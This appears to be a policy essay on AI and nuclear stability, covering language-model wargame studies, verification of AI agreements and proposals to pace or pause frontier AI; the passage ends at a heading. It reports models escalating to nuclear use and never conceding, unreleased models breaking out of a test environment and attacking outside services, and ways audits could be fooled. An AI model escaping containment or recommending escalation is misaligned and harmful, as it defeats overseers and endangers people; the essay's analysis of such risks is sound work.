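A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and leaders would have only part of that time to decide how to respond. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. This could give leaders more time to think. For example, if software cut analysis from ten minutes to one, a president would gain nine minutes.

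Rivals may instead fear that an opponent will use the time saved to attack faster. In November 2026 the New York Times reported on a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science, who wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". This is a Chinese estimate of what might be possible, so it is better evidence of fear in Beijing than of American plans.

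A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has more reason to automate its response. In an essay for the Texas National Security Review, Horowitz (2026) argues that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to ensure retaliation if Soviet leaders were killed, is a precedent. By the same reasoning, better American submarine detection could make Chinese or Russian command systems more dangerous to everyone, including Americans.

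*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that automation could also make nuclear threats more effective in bargaining. A threat is harder to dismiss as a bluff when a leader has handed the launch decision to a machine and cannot back down. The same loss of control means that a false alarm could start a war.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have promised in some form to leave any decision on nuclear use to people (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). But a person who makes the final decision can still depend on software for the warning, the assessment and the list of options. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is being integrated without adequate safeguards, and calls for new safety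 reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test what advice language models might give. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player.

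| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

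GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. If a real adviser behaved like this, a belief that time was running out could be as dangerous as a change in the military balance. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of long games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of these questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear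 option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

The language a model works in can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. With an English prompt, it recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. Because the opponent could not retaliate, the experiment measured how restrained the models were without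 deterrence.

Older experiments also found that models tend to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which all five models did so, and similar results from 2025 with twelve newer ones. None of these results gives the probability of a real nuclear war. The gap between 86 per cent of games in Payne's study and under 2 per cent of answers in Jensen's shows how much the results depend on the design, since a long game with a winner gives a model many chances to escalate and a reason to do so. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. The experiments are more useful for finding faults in a model that might serve as an adviser, such as advice that changes when someone asks the same question again.

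### Whether countermeasures would keep up

Fearon makes a broader case that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If the operation had 1,000 essential steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, all of them would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. An attacker could add backups but could not be sure it had found every way the operation might fail.

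The defender has simpler tasks. It can use decoys, keep bombers in the air or move missiles at random, and even a superintelligence could not predict those moves without information about each random choice. Fearon notes that if the oceans became transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

Fearon also argues that a state needs only a modest nuclear force to resist a far stronger one. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. An AI-driven economic boom would help a state in the first kind of conflict, but in the second,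 the side that cares more can often prevail over a richer rival by accepting more risk.

The main weakness in this case is that a countermeasure that would work in theory could arrive too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If technology advanced ten times faster than before, 110 years' worth of progress would happen during those 11 years of construction.

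An attacker would face delays too, because it would have to build new sensors and missiles and train people to use them. The most worrying advances, such as better analysis of data from existing sensors or a way into a command network, need little new hardware. Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that a leader in AI could confidently plan a disarming strike, but it is less reassuring for a country with a small arsenal during a few years of very fast progress.

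### Acting on fear before the capability exists

China shows how a state can respond to a threat that is still uncertain. It has only about 620 warheads, so it could lose fewer than the United States or Russia before its ability to retaliate was in doubt. Stanciuc reports that China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts and test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. Forecasters expect its arsenal to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. AI is only one possible reason for this expansion, much of which began before the recent advances in language models.

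Waiting for proof would be risky, because a state needs years to build new forces and its rival would keep any breakthrough secret. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if their beliefs are wrong. A nervous government might plan to fire its missiles on warning, before incoming ones land, or give local commanders more authority to launch. Either change would protect its ability to retaliate but make an accidental war more likely.

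One state's fear of attack can also make the other more afraid. Suppose a state in the submarine example wants nothing from a war but believes its rival might attack, and that being attacked would mean a loss of 1,000. With an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each of the rival's boats, it would do better to strike first only if it thought an attack at least 98 per cent likely. If the chance were 90 per cent for each boat, the threshold would fall to 42 per cent. If a single breakthrough had a 90 per cent chance of revealing all the boats together, the threshold would be 11 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, so each state also has to consider whether the other fears an attack enough to strike first.

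The calculation depends on what leaders believe, so a false report of a breakthrough could have the same effect as a true one. Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely and that this kind of mutual fear in an intense crisis is the greater danger.

### Whether faster development could help

Reaching advanced AI sooner might be safer if uncertainty is the problem. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which governments know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares such a period to 1945–1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster and more visible progress would shorten that period.

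Kreps also thinks AGI could help governments avoid misunderstandings. A leader considering a blockade could use it to simulate how the other side might interpret the move and where escalation might follow. Rival governments could agree on common methods for testing their systems and reporting the results, without having to share the systems themselves. If their forecasts were similar, each would have a better idea of what the other expected.

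Her argument depends on governments being able to see one another's progress through signs such as published test results and the computing power used for training. She accepts that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. In another chapter, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that rapid competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. If governments also became more secretive as they sped up, the uncertainty would remain and they would have less time to protect their nuclear forces.

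Kreps makes a good case for openness, but a weaker one for speed. A slower pace with the same openness would also reduce misunderstanding and leave more time to build countermeasures. Openness also carries a risk, because it could show a government clearly that it is about to fall behind.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

A state that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. This is called preventive war, as distinct from preemptive war, in which a state strikes first because an attack seems imminent. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. An intelligence explosion could compress such a shift from decades into months.

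Suppose two states equally share something worth 100, and a war would do 15 worth of damage to each. Today each would have an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth 35 to each and peace is worth 50. Once one state has much better AI, it will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth 75 to it, so it will not accept less than 75, and the other state can expect at most 25. If the weaker state expects that settlement, it would rather fight now for 35. The rising state could offer it 40 for ever, which both would prefer to war now, but nothing would force the rising state to keep its promise once it was stronger.

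If both states have secure nuclear forces and would each lose 1,000 in an all-out war, neither would choose one. But the declining state may still take risks. An action with a 1 per cent chance of causing that war has an expected loss of 10, which is less than the 25 or more the state stands to lose by waiting. It might seize disputed territory, impose a blockade or attack the rival's AI project. It could do so while its deterrent is fully intact, out of fear that the deterrent will no longer work in a few years and that it will then have much less to bargain with.

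Leaders have sometimes reasoned this way, but they have often held back. In 1914 German generals favoured an early war partly because they expected Russia's army to become too strong within a few years. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets tested an atomic bomb in 1949. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and decided against it. In both cases the United States expected to remain secure after its rival had the bomb. A government would have less reason to hold back if it believed a rival's superintelligence would cancel its nuclear deterrent.

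## What verification would have to show, and what can be checked

Governments would have less reason to act on fear if they could see what their rivals were building. Verification means checking that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. Governments could check compliance with the Washington treaty and SALT I from a distance. But AI training happens inside a building, on chips that may be used to answer customers' questions a week later. Checking it would require much closer access, which few governments want to give a rival.

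### Why arms control is rare

Two states that expect an arms race could agree in advance on the balance of power it would produce, and save the money. They seldom do, and in 2016 the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is that inspectors would see more than whether a state is arming. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat, incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting in the other side's inspectors.

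In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. The first state keeps its promise not to arm only if cheating looks like a bad bet. Leaving out the discount for delay, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm quickly succeeds, G is what the cheater gains if it does, and k is the cost of trying. S is the most the agreement can offer for compliance, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If λ is 0.2, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 20, the agreement holds if the chance of detection is at least 31 per cent. If the state could arm faster, so that λ doubled to 0.4, the chance of detection would have to be at least 92 per cent.

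Sometimes satellites and spies can provide that much warning on their own. If they can't, the first state has to admit inspectors, and the inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather attack, or win an arms race, than keep the agreement. If catching cheats takes more access than a state can safely grant, there will be no agreement, even though both sides would be better off with one.

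Coe and Vaynman find that without this second condition, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect inspection, a state would be no worse off than with no agreement, even if its rival cheated, because the rival would have armed anyway. This is less certain for AI, because a country that had disbanded its research teams under an agreement would respond more slowly than one that had kept racing.

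Iraq is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials misread the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

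Between the world wars, Britain's Admiralty thought warships didn't need inspecting because nobody could hide one. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how far its stocks of war material had run down. France might then have doubted British promises to defend it.

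Negotiators can sometimes ease the problem, as they did with the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that eliminated medium- and shorter-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors might see its stealth technology. It later proposed intrusive checks at a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not how it worked. Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar instrument, a neutron detector. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but the detector could tell them apart because their warheads produced different readings.

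The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off is important. But this share does not show how many failures the trade-off caused, because a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can also cite secrecy as its objection. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their own military had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

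### Data centres with military and civilian users

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safest when the limited item is large, slow to produce and unlike civilian goods, and when few other secrets are kept near it. A data centre for frontier AI is large and slow to build. But the same chips can train a model, serve customers or analyse images for an army, and the building looks the same in each case.

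The secrets inside are also unusually easy to steal. They include a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Copying the weights would give a spy the model itself, whereas a spy who copied the plans of a missile would still have to build it.

Banning civilian uses too can make checking easier. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1920s could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to verify by banning all motor vehicles, at great cost to their economies. A ban on large data centres would have the same drawback. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes this as a general dilemma, because almost all technology has both civilian and military uses and states do not want to lose the civilian ones.

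Another possibility is to inspect commercial data centres and leave military ones closed. Similarly, under the nuclear agreement with Iran, inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. For AI, this would work only if the other side could limit how many chips went into the closed sites.

### What START inspectors counted

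*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how nuclear inspectors handled comparable problems. Under START I and New START, the United States and Russia told each other where all their long-range missiles and bombers were. Inspectors visited some of the declared sites, up to a yearly quota, and mostly counted and measured what they found. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, while New START inspectors counted the warheads actually on the missiles.

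Satellites and intelligence agencies, not inspectors, searched for secret bases. START I made their work easier by banning both sides from hiding missile test data.

Declarations help even when they are false. If a state reports the number of weapons at each base, a single visit can expose a lie, whereas a rival would need to know about most of the bases to disprove a total. But a government can stop cooperating when it chooses, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START.

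After inspectors detect a violation, someone has to judge how much it matters, and governments have to respond in time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, its estimate of what one bomb requires, as a significant quantity. It usually inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could make a weapon from the material. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. Critics think that a bomb needs much less material than the agency assumes, and that modern centrifuges have made its inspections too infrequent.

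AI has no accepted equivalent of the 8 kilograms, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. The time limit is also uncertain. The response window is the time a state has, after discovering a rival's breakout, to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. If a secret project would become decisive after 12 months and inspectors discover it after four, the window is eight months. If governments then spend three months arguing about the evidence and six carrying out a response, they finish a month too late. If the project would become decisive after only six months and inspectors still took four to discover it, the same response would finish seven months too late.

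A treaty can also fail even when violations are detected. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied the violation and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI agreements. He divides nuclear agreements into bans on acquiring weapons, limits agreed between Washington and Moscow, and bans on testing. The strongest inspection system for each kind has had no known major failure. Weaker systems did fail, as when Iraq came close to building a bomb at secret sites while the IAEA inspected its declared ones. Governments then sought wider powers for the agency. Baker recommends developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly. He estimates that inspecting data centres would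 cost no more than the nuclear inspections states already accept. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

This record is encouraging, but it includes few serious attempts to cheat, and it can't include violations that nobody noticed. Plutonium is also easier to track than computing power. It is rare and radioactive, and a bomb always needs some minimum amount, whereas the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling.

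### Five ways to check an AI programme

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer is using its declared chips as it claims, and that nobody is secretly using other chips. The study covers projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Maturity in late 2026 | What inspectors learn |
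|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracing chips from the factory** | How many chips exist and who bought them | Older and smuggled chips, and all uses | Technically feasible, but no international register exists | Customers and total computing power |
| **Declaring and inspecting data centres** | Whether declared chips are where the owner says | Hidden sites, and most uses | Nuclear methods could be adapted soon | Locations, capacity and layout |
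| **Auditing training records** | Whether a model came from the declared code and data | Undeclared runs and good forgeries | Companies allow some audits, but methods for rivals are unproven | Possibly algorithms, data and weights |
| **Reporting devices on or near chips** | What the chips are doing | Chips without devices, and sabotaged devices | Basic security features exist, but full systems do not | Little if the devices are secure, a great deal if not |
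| **Intelligence and whistleblowers** | Signs of hidden sites and false records | Well-kept secrets | In use now | Whatever the source knows |

Tracing advanced chips is practical because so few factories can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes recording new chips as they leave the factory and finding existing ones through sales records, electricity use and intelligence gathering. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be kept at a monitored site (16 chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025). At a realistic rate of 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 16 chips would take 18 days to complete a training run of 10²² operations and five years to complete one of 10²⁴. Tracing would also have to cover China's own chip factories, where a secret production line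 could supply unregistered chips.

Once chips are in a declared data centre, inspectors can check a random sample. If the owner has secretly moved 5 per cent of them elsewhere, checking 45 chip locations gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. The inspectors would still not know what the remaining chips were being used for.

They would not find undeclared sites this way either. At the same rate per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s and 40 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to conceal. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever cheats during a pause might take the lead. 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* (roughly, "Rare: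 'AI giant' calls for a global pause in AI development") reports that critics dismissed the company's call for restraint as marketing.

An audit of training records would test whether the developer's account of the training is true. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data used to train it from one copy to the next. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training and compare the results. If a tenth of the intervals were false, repeating 22 would give a 90 per cent chance of including a false one. A false record could still pass if it used data designed to fool the test, which researchers have not worked out how to recognise. Rivals would also need a computer they both trusted to run the test.

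Inspectors would then have to show that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. They could measure a data centre's power use and estimate how much computing it performed, but a small error in that estimate could hide a substantial training run. Suppose the owner of a site capable of 10²⁶ operations reports that its chips ran at 35 per cent of full capacity, all on declared work. If they ran at 45 per cent, the owner has hidden 10²⁵ operations.

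A recent audit shows how sensitive the records are even when the auditors are not from a rival country. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where the missing evidence mattered.

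That arrangement resembles one of Coe and Vaynman's remedies, in which a third party sees the secrets and reports only whether a state has complied. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to go further by having outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. A third party is harder to find between governments, because each would worry that the other had recruited spies among the inspectors, as the CIA did in Iraq.

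Devices on the chips could reduce how much any person has to see. Some chips already start up only with approved software and can certify which program they are running. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually allow more precise verification than any other method. But each government would have to trust hardware designed by its rival's companies, and owners might have to replace older chips. A network tap, which intercepts the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work, avoids some of these problems because both governments could examine it before installation. The strongest versions would require redesigning the equipment around the chips.

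Ideally, a device would report only whether the owner had kept to the rules. But if someone broke into it, it might leak the model's weights. A device that could also switch chips off would give whoever controlled it power over another country's economy, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Intelligence agencies are the main defence against hidden sites. Baker found that the IAEA probably could not identify secret nuclear facilities without tips from these agencies. An IAEA visit then makes the finding credible to countries that would not trust a spy agency alone. Luck also helps, as when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute and exposed much of Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme.

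Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. If each of 500 people on a project had a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the project would have a 92 per cent chance of being exposed that year. With 50 people, the chance would be 22 per cent. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people and become harder to discover. Even a large project may escape early exposure, as the huge Soviet biological weapons programme did.

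Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could defeat the chip-based methods until researchers have built and tested them properly. Combining imperfect methods can make a project harder to hide. If chip records, power data and informants each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a project, it would have a 12.5 per cent chance of escaping all three. But a government that controlled the chip factory, the power company and the police might defeat all three methods at once.

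### Whether limiting compute still limits capability

Even perfect checks on compute would be of little use if a developer could build a dangerous model with very little compute. The early case for compute thresholds was reasonable because pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, then took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, and more compute reliably produced a better model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how this link between compute and model quality has weakened. Developers now also improve models by training them on other models' answers and artificial data, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems.

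In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations") reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said this threshold alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in appearing efficient, but McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors.

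Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold less useful over time. The table shows what it would take to match a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations if algorithms became three times as efficient every year. It assumes a 100-day training run and 2025 chip prices.

| Years later | Operations needed | H100 chips | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $900 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | $100 million |
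| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | $11 million |

Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller data centres and monitor many more businesses that pose no danger. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to check because it can take place on ordinary computers and in people's heads.

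*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most Claude models but perhaps not the strongest, Fable and Mythos. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and methods that became available in 2026 reduce the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. Both the operation count for Fable 5.0 and the factor of three are guesses, but Nesov's reading of the disclosure is sound.

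Besides training, developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms and to run the finished model. Someone with 3,000 hidden chips might train a capable system but could run far fewer copies of it than a rival with a million chips. A limit on a country's total stock of chips should therefore be more durable than a limit on the size of one training run. It would also be easier to verify, since inspectors would not need to know what each chip was doing, but it would restrict civilian uses much more.

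Such a limit is conceivable for now because chip production is concentrated. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) cites estimates that Western control over chips and the tools for making them has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, a system based on tracing chips would be much easier to set up in the next few years than in the late 2030s.

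Limits could also be based on measurements of the models themselves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) considers a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to set limits by how well a model predicts text at the end of pre-training. Such a limit would miss improvements from later training, so developers could meet it and then do more reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would instead combine tests of a finished model's abilities with checks on whether it can evade monitoring and how much of the company's research AI performs. Those tests indicate danger better than a count of operations does, but they require access to the models that companies and governments most want to protect.

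### The objection that AI cannot be counted

Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector taking an inventory would notice no change. They also expect that China would cheat while American law held American companies to the rules. They say Claude wrote most of the section that contains the argument about counting, using ideas from a conversation with one of them.

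Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with equipment that has two uses. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make material for bombs once their owner rearranges them, so the IAEA tracks the material rather than trying to infer the owner's intentions. An AI agreement could similarly limit how much computing a country does, and inspectors would not have to determine the purpose of every calculation.

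Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on tracking chips. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them and cloud access to them. They concede that enforcement is currently leaky, which is a problem for their policy as well as for an agreement. Denial does not require China's consent, but it gives American officials no right to enter a Chinese data centre.

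Inspections could help the more open country most, although the fear that an agreement would bind only that country is reasonable. China can learn about American AI from the press, company filings and published research, while American officials have fewer such sources on China. During the Cold War, the United States favoured inspections partly because it believed its openness put it at a disadvantage. The same difference in openness may make China as reluctant to accept inspections as the Soviet Union was.

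The objection is much harder to answer for models that already exist. The weights fit on a few hard drives, and no inspector could prove that a government had deleted every copy. Verification therefore has to work before or during training. It could not confirm that an advance had been reversed, as START inspectors could confirm that a missile had been destroyed.

Fujimoto and Benz also point out that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, while no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments. Chips can be physically counted, but as algorithms improve, the count becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do.

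Dodge and Hochberg's historical argument is about political will. Other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the American think tank where Dodge works, complains that Washington also tends to avoid confronting violators to protect the negotiations. Better sensors would not solve this. An agreement could specify in advance what each side may do after a given violation, such as resuming its own training runs, but each side's leaders would still have to decide whether the evidence justified acting.

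## Agreements to slow or pause frontier AI, and how long they could hold

An agreement can hold despite imperfect inspection if a cheater would need so long to gain a decisive lead that its rival could respond first. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 would give the rival very different amounts of time, because they limit different things for different periods.

### Proposals from a ban to a speed limit

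The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to stop progress towards superintelligence. Its draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is already above the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

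Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They want nearly every country to join. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that refused to join. The proposal estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

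Plan A would allow much more AI progress before a pause. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that published a widely read forecast of AI disaster in 2025, lays out the plan in *AI 2040* as a scenario it recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

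In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the Plan A project, proposes that if the deal collapsed, both countries should lose the computing capacity they had added since signing it. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a world war.

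*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not call on anyone to slow down. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

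Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to start slowing down now. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they can fly, and left stricter measures for later. He had changed his mind by September because AI was speeding up AI research much faster than before, and because in July a group of unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

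*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

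"Pacing" could therefore cover many different policies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a more specific version, in which governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would have incentives to move chips and staff into safety research or into new uses for existing models. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

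| | Trigger | Limits | Duration | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's draft** | Agreement between Washington and Beijing | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and bans on some research | Possibly decades | When superintelligence can be built safely |
| **Plan A** | A deal in 2029, then AI as good as top experts | No advances at the frontier during the pause | Five-year pause | Restart in 2040, or loss of new compute if the deal fails |
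| **IFP's version of pacing** | Automated research crosses a set threshold | Chips and staff move to safety or applications | Not fixed | When safety work allows the research to continue |
| **Amodei's plan** | AI is already speeding up AI research | Evaluators, shared standards and speed limits | Even an extra year or two would help | None needed, as development never stops |

The employees' statement is missing from the table because it asks for the means to pace development and leaves the terms open.

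A threshold works only if both sides can tell when AI has reached it. IFP points out that Anthropic's tests suggest its Mythos models have put AI on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A rule that took effect when progress sped up would already apply according to Anthropic's tests, but not according to Epoch AI's. MIRI's limit on training operations is easier to define, but it shares the weakness of other compute thresholds.

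### Anthropic's condition for a pause

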